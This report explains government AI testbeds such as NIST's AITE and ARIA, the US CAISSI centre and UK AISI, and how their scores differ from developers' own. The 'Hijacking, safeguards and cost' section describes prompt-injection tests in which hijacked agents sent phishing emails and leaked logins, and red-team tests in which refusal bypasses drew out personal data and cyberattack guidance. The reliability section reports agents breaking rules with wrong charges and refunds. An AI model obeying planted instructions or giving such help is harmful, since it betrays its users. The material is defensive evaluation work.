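# Government-run AI testbeds and how their results compare with developers' own evaluations

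## What is a government AI testbed, and who runs one?

A government AI testbed is a standing set-up of data, computers, procedures and scoring that a public body uses to test many AI models in the same way. Governments have reason to run one because most of the scores released with a new model come from the company that built it, which chooses the tests, runs them and decides which results to publish. Since late 2023, several governments have created bodies that run their own tests. The best known are Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and two programmes inside the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards.

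Huang (2022), in *Creating an AI Testbed for Government*, described a testbed as a facility whose specialist staff evaluate one type of technology with a range of tools and methods. Huang wanted NIST to run one for the AI systems that federal agencies buy. Instead of applying a uniform set of tests, a team would decide how to examine each system and then write a report card for it. Today's programmes tend to give several models the same tasks, because one model's score means little without another to compare it with.

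### The basic terms

Suppose a company called Alder releases a model named Wren. Alder's engineers test Wren on a public set of 200 programming problems, each with an automatic check of whether the answer works. Wren solves 168, and Alder announces a score of 84%. A month later, a government institute runs Wren on the same problems, with the software and settings it uses for every model, and Wren solves 142, or 71%. The institute then tests Wren on 100 more problems that its staff wrote and have never shown to anyone outside, and Wren solves 62 of them.

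The 200 problems and their automatic checks make up a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. Alder's 84% is a self-reported result, which is a score that a developer publishes about its own model. The testbed is everything the institute keeps to test the next model: the computers, the common software and settings, the scoring and the private problems. The private problems are held-out data, which NIST calls "sequestered" or "blind" data.

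All three figures for Wren can be correct. Alder may have allowed Wren several attempts at each problem, the institute's software may have suited Wren badly, or the public problems may have been in Wren's training text. The figures alone are not enough to tell which of these happened. The 62% is a score on a different benchmark, so the gap between 84% and 62% reflects a change of questions as well as a change of tester. Comparing 84% with 71% is cleaner because the questions were the same.

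### How a government gets hold of a model

Public bodies test models under three arrangements, which differ mainly in whose consent they need. A developer can volunteer a model for a test on hidden data, or give the government a model before release under an agreement. The government can also download a model that is already public without asking anyone's permission.

NIST (2026) announced its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) on 27 July. The programme relies on volunteers to supply models and data. Those who submit models learn how they perform against others on data that none of the developers has seen. Those who supply data, such as a laboratory with an unpublished set of images and a task it cares about, get careful measurements of leading models without running the tests themselves. According to NIST's *FAQs*, anyone who accepts the rules can take part with any model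 that works with the programme's interface. NIST promises to protect data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for material that is sensitive but not secret.

AITE is still very small. According to the programme's road map (NIST, 2026), it started with three tests and results from only one model, so those results could not be used to compare models. NIST plans to expand it in four phases towards hundreds of tasks, but has set no dates because the pace depends on NIST's capacity and on how many outsiders want to join. Because participation is voluntary, developers that expect poor results can stay away. NIST also intends to evaluate open-source models, which would fill part of that gap.

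Governments test models before release under agreements with individual companies. In the United States, the agreements are with the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a part of NIST that was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. MeriTalk reported that its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. That total also includes evaluations of released models, so the number of pre-release tests is smaller.

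Such an agreement gives the government access that no customer has. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards, or none. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitors meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. This access matters for dangerous subjects because testers want to know whether a model could help plan a cyberattack, for example, and they can't find out if it refuses. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part.

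Britain's AISI tests on the same basis. Its site lists two pre-release evaluations that it ran jointly with its US counterpart in late 2024, one of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1. A year later, AISI examined a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5.

Government testing of AI models is voluntary for developers in the United States, under an executive order from the present administration. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed by President Trump on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, tells agencies to design a process by which a developer can let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before passing it to other trusted partners. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* reports that a separate clause rules out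 any mandatory licence or clearance. It adds that Trump pulled an earlier draft in May, partly because the review window was longer. Officials finished the framework for this process in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had still not released it. Outsiders therefore could not check what the government would ask of a developer that took part.

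Testing before release may also depend on the developer's home government, even when the developer and tester are both willing. In October 2026, The Straits Times published *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters summary of a Telegraph story. The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute before release, but had now dropped the request. The Telegraph was the only source for the claim, and neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had responded to Reuters by the time it published. If the report is right, Britain's early access to American models depended for a time on whether the US government objected.

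A government agency can test an open-weight model without negotiating access, because the developer has published the model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, and anyone with enough computing power can download and run them. CAISI has assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and NIST also lists an earlier evaluation of several models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. Testers can run their copy on their own machines as often as they like, and can alter it to see what happens. The drawback is that the model is already public by the time the agency has a result.

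British testers have used this freedom to measure how far open models trail closed models, which only their developers can run. In 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. No developer is well placed to measure this lag, because the same tester has to run rival companies' models under the same conditions.

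An agency can buy access to a released closed model like any other customer, but it gets the customer version, with safeguards in place, running on the developer's servers.

The route also determines which comparisons with a developer's own scores are possible. AITE's tasks are private, so a developer will normally have no published score on them, and AITE results can only rank models against one another. Developers usually publish scores on public benchmarks for their open-weight models, and an agency can rerun those benchmarks on the same parameters. Comparison is harder when a model is tested before release, because the government's copy may have fewer safeguards than the product or be an earlier snapshot of it, in which case the two sets of scores describe slightly different models.

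### The main programmes

AITE and CAISSI are both part of NIST but have different origins. NIST has run public evaluations of computer systems for decades, including text search from 1992, speech and speaker recognition, and face recognition, where vendors hand over software that NIST runs on images they have never seen. In these programmes, NIST sets every entrant the same task, withholds the answers and scores all entrants by the same rule. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* presents AITE as the latest of these programmes, which belong to the agency's Information Technology Laboratory. CAISSI descends from the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023 to give the government its own way to judge advanced models. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) still showed the laboratory and the centre as separate parts of its AI work. When a headline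 reports that "NIST tested" a model, it matters which of the two ran the test, because AITE began with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, while CAISSI looks for threats to national security.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's remit covers "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also covers comparing American and "adversary" systems, and searching the latter for backdoors. It is uncertain whether the public will continue to see the results. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, said that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had been asking since August why its reports on particular AI systems had stopped appearing. The centre is still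 publishing advice on how to test AI, and on 24 November it released draft guidance for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is Trump's preferred term for AI, and uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using it.)

UK AISI publishes far more than the American centre. Its blog reports results on cyber capability, chemistry and biology, the strength of safeguards, and how models behave as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It also releases much of its software for free, including Inspect, a framework for running evaluations. Funding explains some of the difference, since the American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget according to the same Associated Press account.

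The word testbed fits Singapore's work more loosely, because Singapore has put much of its effort into tools that companies can use on their own products. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points evaluators to two of these tools in *Best Practice*, a guide that institutes from ten governments completed in July 2026. One is Moonshot, a program with many public benchmarks already installed. The other is a "starter kit" from the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority for testing applications built on language models. Testers in Singapore often test a finished application, such as a program that sorts job applicants, and the same model can do well in one application and badly in another.

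Japan and South Korea both opened AI safety institutes in 2024. They work on guidance and research, and they belong to the international network that issued the guide. The European Union's Testing and Experimentation Facilities, which started in 2023, are instead physical and virtual sites where companies can try out AI products, including robots, in health care, farming and food, manufacturing and city services. A company might test whether a harvesting robot works in a field, for example, so the results have little to do with the scores that developers publish for general-purpose models.

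| Programme | Owner | Start | What it tests | Voluntary? | Results public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AITE | NIST, Information Technology Laboratory | July 2026 | Models on private data; at first, three image-analysis tasks | Yes | Yes, on a planned leaderboard |
| CAISSI (formerly CAISI) | NIST, US Department of Commerce | November 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute | National-security risks; American and foreign models | Yes before release; open-weight models need no consent | Some until mid-2026; in November ABC News reported a halt |
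| UK AISI | UK government | November 2023 | Cyber, chemical and biological capability; safeguards; agents' behaviour | Yes before release; open-weight models need no consent | Many |
| Moonshot and starter kit | Singapore government and its AI Verify Foundation | Moonshot: 2024 | Language models and applications built on them | Yes; companies can run the tests themselves | The company decides |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Japanese government | February 2024 | Mainly guidance and joint exercises | Yes | Joint exercises |
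| Korea AI Safety Institute | South Korean government | November 2024 | Mainly research and joint exercises | Yes | Joint exercises |
| Testing and Experimentation Facilities | European Union and member states | January 2023 | AI products in four sectors | Yes | Mostly for the client only |

### The international network

The British and American institutes date from the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023. Other countries followed, and at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo announced a network to connect the institutes, according to TIME. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) reports that Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement the network is based on and seemed possible members, but that in September the United States confirmed Kenya as the last member for the time being. Germany has since taken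 part in another way, by issuing a joint statement with Britain in June 2026 on testing advanced AI and managing its risks.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024), dated 21 November, described them as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. They agreed to work on four areas: safety research, good practice in testing, common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and sharing information with countries at every stage of development. Governments and foundations also committed more than $11 million to research on a related problem, synthetic content such as faked images, including $7.2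 million over four years from South Korea.

The members had already run a joint test of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, led by technical staff from the American, British and Singaporean institutes. It covered general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and "closed-domain" hallucination, in which a model makes false statements about material it has been given. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* concludes from the exercise that small differences in procedure, and in how testers tuned the model, can affect the results. This applied even to cooperating institutes that were testing one model and had no product to sell, so a gap between a government's score and a developer's is, taken alone, weak evidence that the developer has done anything improper. A later joint exercise, in July 2025, tested agents and covered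 leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members stayed the same, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the need for the science of measurement to keep pace with the technology, which it linked to public trust and wider use of AI. The British and American institutes had also dropped "safety" from their names by then.

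Testing was among the network's aims from the start, so the focus that came with its new name is more a narrower version of the old programme than a departure from it. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a guide that gives a fair idea of how narrow the focus is. The guide is for third-party evaluators, who are independent of the developer, and covers only automated tests, in which software grades the answers. It explains how to choose a benchmark, how to draw out a model's best performance and how to find faults in the test itself. It does not cover attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, or studies of how much a model helps a human user. It also omits the interpretation of results, although in 2024 the members had hoped to find a common approach to it.

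*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AISI, 2026) describes three papers in which individual members of the network took up some of the harder questions. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should disclose as much as they can about their methods while withholding dangerous details and private test questions. France's institute advised testers with little time or money to settle first what decision a result will inform and what result would change that decision. Singapore's institute asked how to test a whole AI system as people use it, instead of the model alone. The network plans to take up agents next.

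## What do the testbeds try to measure?

Most government tests measure capability, which is what a model can do on a set task. Others measure whether an attacker can hijack an agent, how well safeguards hold, what a result costs, whether a system works every time, and what happens when people use it. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### Capability

AITE began with three narrow tasks. In each, the model receives an image with written instructions and answers in text. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the quantum science test has 641 trials about quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that hold single electrons. Physicists tune these devices largely by intuition and trial and error, which becomes impractical as the devices grow. The genomics test has 10,000 trials on genetic variants, the places where a person's DNA differs from a reference genome. Experts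 must check such variants carefully when building the reference data that laboratories use to validate clinical tests. The public safety test has 3,000 trials in which models look for emergencies, a task people do poorly when watching many camera feeds.

NIST scores each task differently. For quantum dots it uses mean squared error, which squares the distance between the model's answer and the right one, so one large error counts more than several small ones. For genomics it uses the average error rate. For the public safety test it uses a detection cost function, which can penalise a missed emergency more heavily than a false alarm.

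NIST presents all three as basic abilities and plans harder versions as models improve. In the programme's FAQs, it also warns against expecting models to perform similarly on new data and tasks. A good result on the genomics test is therefore evidence of a model's ability on that task and that collection of images, but only weak evidence of its ability in biology generally.

CAISSI tests capability mainly in the dangerous subjects within its remit, but its comparisons of American and Chinese models have also covered software engineering, science and mathematics. Some of its tests come from outside partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported in October on DualChem, a benchmark from the company Scale AI that should help agencies judge the risk a model poses in chemistry. A high score on such a test is a warning, but a low score is reassuring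 only if the testers tried hard to get the model's best work.

### Hijacking, safeguards and cost

Attackers can hide instructions in the emails and web pages that an AI agent reads. An agent that follows them instead of its user's request has been hijacked. Testers measure resistance to hijacking by giving an agent an ordinary task, planting hostile instructions in the material it will read, and counting how often it follows them. CAISI did this in its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models, using a simulated environment where hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away login details.

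Tests of safeguards instead treat the user as the attacker. Testers ask for help with something harmful, often using a known trick for getting around refusals, and record whether the model complies. NIST has also run a test like this with outside participants. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that participants got some systems to disclose personal data or give guidance for cyberattacks, and that NIST never published the finished report. Participants also found some categories in NIST's own risk framework too vague to apply, which is a serious problem because testers then can't count violations.

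A safeguards result applies only to the version tested, and testing a model without its safeguards can't show how hard they are to bypass.

Cost is easier to measure, but prices can mislead. Developers charge by the token, a chunk of text a few characters long, and a model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use if it needs many of them. CAISI therefore compared what DeepSeek's models and an American model each cost to reach a similar level of performance.

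### Reliability

Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of its attempts at a task, and each attempt is independent. The chance that it succeeds in all five of five attempts is 0.8^5, or 33%. The chance that it fails all five is 0.2^5, or 0.03%, so it succeeds at least once 99.97% of the time. A developer could accurately report 80%, 33% or 99.97% for this agent. Researchers call the chance of succeeding in all k attempts pass^k, and the chance of succeeding in at least one of them pass@k.

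Which figure matters depends on the use. A programmer who can check five attempts and keep the best one cares about the 99.97%, but an airline whose agent issues refunds without supervision cares more about the 33%.

The average also hides where the failures fall. Compare the agent above with one that always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 20:

| | Succeeds 80% of the time on every task | Always solves the same 80% of tasks |
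|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 33% | 80% |
| Tasks solved in at least one of five runs | 99.97% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency (0 to 1) | 0.36 | 1 |

An operator can avoid giving the second agent the 20 tasks it fails, but can't do the same with the first. The last row uses a measure from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time.

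Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures in the study, which borrows its approach from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill. The measures fall into four groups:

- Consistency covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same types of action in the same order, and consume similar amounts of money and time.
- Robustness is the share of its normal accuracy that an agent keeps when something changes. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. The researchers rephrased instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail.
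- Predictability compares an agent's stated confidence with its results.
- Safety, in the study's narrow sense, covers how often an agent breaks a rule during its work and how much harm that could do.

Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination, which are easy to confuse. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence matches its success rate. But its confidence doesn't help identify which tasks it failed. That requires discrimination, which means higher confidence on the tasks the agent gets right than on those it gets wrong.

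Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing and work with files, and τ-bench simulates airline customer service. Every model attempted every task five times. The team also ran five rewordings of each instruction and tests in which tools failed with a probability of 20%. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and another language model checked the record for broken rules.

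Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had solved in another run. They tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but several did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the request. Calibration improved in recent models, but discrimination (how well a model's confidence separates its successes from its failures) did not improve on GAIA. The newest models broke fewer rules. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

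The researchers leave safety out of the overall reliability score and report it separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have an excellent average.

Reliability is worth measuring separately because two agents with equal accuracy can be very different to work with, as the table shows. Rabanser and colleagues accept the objection that a good enough model would be reliable anyway, but only for a model that never fails. They also accept that consistency isn't always a virtue, since someone who wants ideas may prefer an agent that gives different answers each time.

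The study covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold each (the software that lets a model act as an agent), and its safety scores depend on a language model's judgement. The choice and weighting of the measures are also partly subjective. The finding about slow improvement is therefore more secure for these two set-ups than for agents in general.

The same group took its results to NIST after CAISI released a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asked for reliability to be a standard objective alongside capability. NIST's draft treats the number of attempts per question as a setting to weigh against cost, but the Princeton researchers wanted repeated runs to be a basic requirement, along with reworded prompts, deliberate faults and a record of the agent's confidence. They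 asked testers to release transcripts and to report how much results vary between runs and how bad the worst failures are. They also wanted claims to depend on whether a person will check the agent's work, because 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but far too low for a system that acts alone.

The best argument for testing reliability is that NIST already agrees in principle, since its AI Risk Management Framework makes "valid and reliable" the foundation of trustworthy AI. The argument against it is cost. Running a test five times costs about five times as much as running it once, even before adding reworded prompts or injected faults, and many outside testers have little money. On agent reliability, the international network's July guide, which builds on the NIST draft, only refers readers to Rabanser and colleagues.

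In its road map, NIST promises to report measures of uncertainty with each AITE score. These will help readers judge how precisely NIST has estimated an average, but even a precise average of 80% could belong to either agent in the table.

### Does a test measure what it names?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. A test called "medical reasoning" has poor construct validity if a model can pass by recognising how examiners phrase correct answers. External validity is the degree to which a test's results hold in ordinary use.

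The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to check construct validity by defining exactly what they want to measure, stating what they have left out, and explaining why the chosen tasks and scoring fit that definition. They should also read some of the questions themselves where they can. The guide warns that automation can lead testers to favour whatever a machine can grade easily, and recommends comparing a sample of the automatic grades with human judgements.

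τ-bench is a good benchmark to examine in this way. Its agents talk to simulated customers, look up records, change bookings and issue refunds. A reader would naturally take the score as a measure of how well an agent serves airline customers.

The first problem is the answer key. Rabanser and colleagues cite Cuadron and colleagues (2025), who found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. An agent could serve the customer correctly and still fail, so the score partly measured agreement with a faulty key. When Rabanser and colleagues used only the 26 sound tasks, accuracy rose significantly for all agents. Some of that rise could come from the removed tasks being harder, but the agents' calibration also improved, as one would expect if the old key had marked confident, correct answers as wrong.

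Even in the corrected version, the success rate alone doesn't show whether an agent checked the customer's identity and charged the right amount, which are both part of good service. To find out, the researchers had a language model check the full transcripts. The conditions are also artificial, with simulated customers and a small, fixed set of tools. Rewording a request did little to lower most leading models' performance under these conditions, but it caused pronounced drops for several on GAIA, where an agent has many more ways to go wrong.

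On this evidence, the original airline test was a poor measure even of whether agents complete requests. The corrected version is a fair measure of that for one simulated service desk. A claim about customer service in general would need much more evidence.

### Tests with people: ARIA

Some effects of AI appear only when people use it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates capability tests from impact tests. Impact tests treat the AI's help as an intervention, like a drug in a medical trial, and measure its effect on human subjects. In an uplift study, which is a test of this kind, one group attempts a task with the model, another attempts it with, for example, only an internet search, and the researchers compare the results. CAISSI's draft guidance on such studies is open for comment until 22 February.

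NIST's broadest attempt to bring people into testing is Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Mark Przybocki, a NIST division chief, said that a single number is "often insufficient" to describe how well an AI system performs (quoted in GovCIO Media & Research, *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*). The pilot, ARIA 0.1, tested complete applications built on language models. Five organisations submitted seven applications between them (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*).

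NIST chose three harmless scenarios to stand in for serious risks. In TV Spoilers, an application had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, which represented protecting private or dangerous information. In Meal Planner, the application had to respect a user's diet, which represented the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias. In Pathfinder, it had to give accurate travel advice, because models can confidently state false information.

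Each application went through three levels of testing, which NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) defines by their purpose:

1. Model testing confirms the abilities that the developer claims. Testers used a fixed list of prompts, such as asking for a Fourth of July barbecue menu that suits someone with a nut allergy.
2. Red-teaming puts the application under stress. People tried to make it reveal spoilers, suggest forbidden ingredients or invent places.
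3. Field testing examines regular use. People planned a meal or a trip in their own words, then answered questions about whether they trusted the application and would follow its advice.

An application broke one of the pilot's rules, or guardrails, if it released prohibited information or withheld permitted information. It therefore couldn't get a perfect record by refusing every request.

The pilot report from NIST (2025) shows that it was often difficult to decide whether an application had broken a guardrail. Seven annotators made 1,582 judgements on 508 conversations. In one set of judgements, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and couldn't tell 111 times. In a smaller set that NIST calls calibrated, they answered yes 49 times and no 218 times. Violations made up 29% of the clear answers in the first set and 18% in the second. The sets may cover different conversations, and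 neither percentage is a failure rate for ordinary use, since red-teamers were trying to cause violations.

NIST combined the annotators' judgements and the testers' questionnaires into a Contextual Robustness Index, which runs from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. In one of the report's three worked examples, a meal planner scored 6.30 in model testing, 3.39 in red-teaming and 2.80 in field testing. In another, the order was reversed, with an application in the TV scenario scoring 2.29 in model testing, 3.55 in red-teaming and 4.29 in field testing. In all three examples, the overall score equals the highest of the three test scores.

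A developer who ran only the fixed prompts would have overestimated the risk in ordinary use of the meal planner and underestimated it for the TV application. Users can also miss problems. In the meal planner's field test, the score from users' answers was 2.03, while the score from annotators who read similar conversations was 3.56.

These numbers can't support much more than that, because the fixed list for Meal Planner had only eight prompts and NIST is still working out how to express the uncertainty in the index. NIST also warns against comparing the three applications, because each did a different task. The field testers were told to imagine that they wanted a recipe or a trip, and someone with a real allergy might read the answer more carefully. ARIA was therefore more a trial of a method than an assessment of products, and NIST does not present it as a certification.

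Singapore has also tested whole applications, but in working businesses. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* (2025) describes a pilot that included an airport assistant, a bank's internal chatbot and a tool for summarising medical reports. These tests come closer to real use than ARIA's scenarios, but results from an airport and a bank are hard to compare.

### TEVV-Athlon

NIST next drafted a method that organisations can use to design their own assessments. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduced the draft on 7 August, and the comment period closed on 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. As in a decathlon, a system goes through several events, which produce data on the concepts the organisation cares about.

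Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the four stages. A hospital that wants software to summarise patients' records might use them like this:

1. Articulate and organize: the hospital decides what it needs to know, such as whether summaries leave out allergies.
2. Define and construct: it defines an omission and builds the tests, perhaps a set of old records and a trial with nurses.
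3. Apply and measure: it runs the tests and collects the data.
4. Synthesize and interrogate: it puts the results together and asks what they support, including what nobody tested.

The draft has no standard list of tests that every system must pass. Marks, a risk consultant, approves because he has seen organisations get good at completing assessments without assessing the right risk. He also points to the draft's discussion of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure tends to stop being useful once people make it a target. A developer who tunes a model to a benchmark may raise its score without making it more useful.

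This freedom makes results harder to compare. Two hospitals that follow all four stages may end up with different tests, and a vendor can design an assessment around its product's strengths. AITE tests every model on the same images with the same scoring, which makes results easier to compare, but the task may not matter to a particular buyer.

### Discrimination and other harms in use

Civil-society groups object that automated benchmarks, as NIST's draft guide describes them, leave out some of the most important harms. The *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations, argues that a carefully run test can still miss discrimination if nobody set out to look for it.

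The alliance had tried the draft guidance in its own test of whether several language models showed racial bias when they recommended houses, including "steering", which means directing buyers towards or away from areas because of their race. It concluded that the most important decisions were the early ones about what to measure, and that existing benchmarks weren't made to detect this type of harm. The alliance scored its test automatically, but staff who checked the raw data found invented information and faulty prompts that the automatic scoring had missed.

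The groups asked NIST to include the legal concepts of disparate treatment and disparate impact in its guidance for high-stakes uses such as housing, lending and employment. Disparate treatment occurs when a system gives different answers to people who differ only in race or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a system's results disadvantage one group more than others. The groups also wanted separate results for each protected group, human review, field testing, and monitoring after release.

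Their complaint is more about scope than about automation. A computer can easily send a model two requests that differ only in the buyer's race and compare the answers. Disparate impact is harder to test this way, because it depends on who uses the system and what happens to them afterwards.

NIST had conceded part of the point before the letter arrived. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft in January, states that automated benchmark evaluations "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives" and that CAISI expects to write guidelines for other types. *AI Test, Evaluation, Validation and Verification (TEVV)* lists mitigating harmful bias among the characteristics of trustworthy systems and says that each characteristic needs its own set of measurements. ARIA and TEVV-Athlon also allow for evidence from people and from use.

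None of these measures is a test for discrimination. ARIA's meal planner comes closest, but an application that remembers a user's nut allergy could still discriminate, for example by steering a Black family away from a neighbourhood. TEVV-Athlon would let a lender examine disparate impact but would not require it.

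## How is a test built and run outside the developer's control?

A public body needs a test that the developer can't see in advance or adjust afterwards. AITE uses secret questions. CAISI often starts from public benchmarks and an open-weight model, and controls the machines, settings and scoring.

### AITE from submission to score

According to NIST's road map, an AITE test runs like this:

1. A data provider gives NIST an unpublished dataset and a task. In the early phases, NIST chooses among offers by how easy each test would be to add and how much impact it would have.
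2. NIST publishes a specification that fixes the input, the form of the answer and the scoring formula, but keeps the data private.
3. A model provider submits a model. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as its capacity allows.
4. NIST gives the model every item in the test, compares its answers with the correct ones and computes the score.
5. NIST posts the score on a public leaderboard with the model's name and a measure of uncertainty.

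NIST promises to post results for all submitted systems and to name the organisations behind them. A developer therefore can't submit a system in secret and announce its score only if it is good.

A hidden test is reliable only if its answer key is correct, and NIST made its three keys in different ways. In the quantum dot test, each image is a small piece of a charge stability diagram, which plots how a device's electrical response changes as physicists vary the voltages on it. The model gives the probabilities of no dot, a single dot and a double dot. According to the specification (NIST, 2026), an algorithm based on established physics produced the correct answers, and four experts independently checked all of them.

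The score for an image is the average of the squared errors in the three probabilities. Suppose the image shows a double dot, and the model gives that answer a probability of 0.7 and the other two 0.1 and 0.2. The errors are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, so the score is about 0.05. A model that was certain of a wrong answer would score 0.67.

In the genomics test, each image has its own prompt, which lists the variants that the image supposedly shows. The model decides whether the whole list is correct. Most of the genome contains no variants, so NIST (2026) chose images from difficult regions. The score is the average of the rate at which the model accepts faulty lists and the rate at which it rejects correct ones. A model that approved every list would score 0.50, because it would accept every faulty list and reject no correct ones.

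For the public safety test, NIST (2026) took still frames from scripted videos that human annotators had watched and labelled. The model receives three frames in order and answers yes or no. NIST weights a false alarm 20 times as heavily as a missed emergency, though many readers would expect the reverse, and assumes that only 1% of scenes are emergencies. With these settings, even a tiny rate of false alarms dominates the score.

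As of mid-August, the only entry in NIST's *AITE Test Results* was "Example Model 1", an open-source model from autumn 2025 that NIST does not name. NIST opened the evaluation period that month but does not appear to have posted a result for any outside developer's model since. Lower scores are better on all three tests, and the third column shows the score a system would get by ignoring the images and always giving the same answer.

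| Test | What the model decides | Best score without looking | Example Model 1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Probability of no dot, one dot or two | 0.22 or lower | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
| Genomics | Whether a list of variants is all correct | 0.50 | 0.56 (0.55 to 0.57) |
| Public safety | Whether three frames show an emergency | 0.01 (raw) or 1 (normalised) | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

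On the first two tests, the model did worse than a system that didn't use the images at all. On quantum dots, the model could have scored 0.22 or better by giving every state a probability of one third, so it must often have given high probabilities to wrong answers.

The third score, 0.069, is harder to interpret because NIST's specification defines both a raw cost and a normalised cost, and its results table does not indicate which one it shows. The normalised cost is the raw cost divided by 0.01, the cost of never raising an alarm. If 0.069 is a raw cost, the model did about seven times worse than a system that never raised an alarm, because it raised false alarms in roughly 0.3% of ordinary scenes. If it is normalised, the model raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of emergencies, which would be a very good result. The score is more likely to be normalised, because NIST calls that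 version its final metric.

One example model is enough to show that the scoring works. In the first phase, NIST plans to accept only "a very limited number" of further tests and models while its staff practise working with outsiders. It plans to add more types of task and more ways to score them in the second phase, take on large numbers of tests and models in the third, and continue that growth in the fourth as needs change.

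### Face recognition: the same design after years of use

AITE could become something like NIST's face recognition tests if enough developers take part. In those tests, developers package their algorithms as software libraries with an interface NIST specifies, so NIST can feed in images and collect answers without knowing how the algorithms work. The main dataset in NIST's 2019 report on identification, which means finding one person in a large collection of faces, had 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people.

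That evaluation ran in three rounds during 2018, and developers received technical feedback between rounds. This let them improve their software without seeing the images, although repeated scores on the same hidden data can reveal a little about it. One dataset came from the internet, and NIST acknowledged that it was "not truly sequestered", even though developers did not know what it contained. NIST published results for 127 algorithms from 41 developers in November 2018 and later added 76 more.

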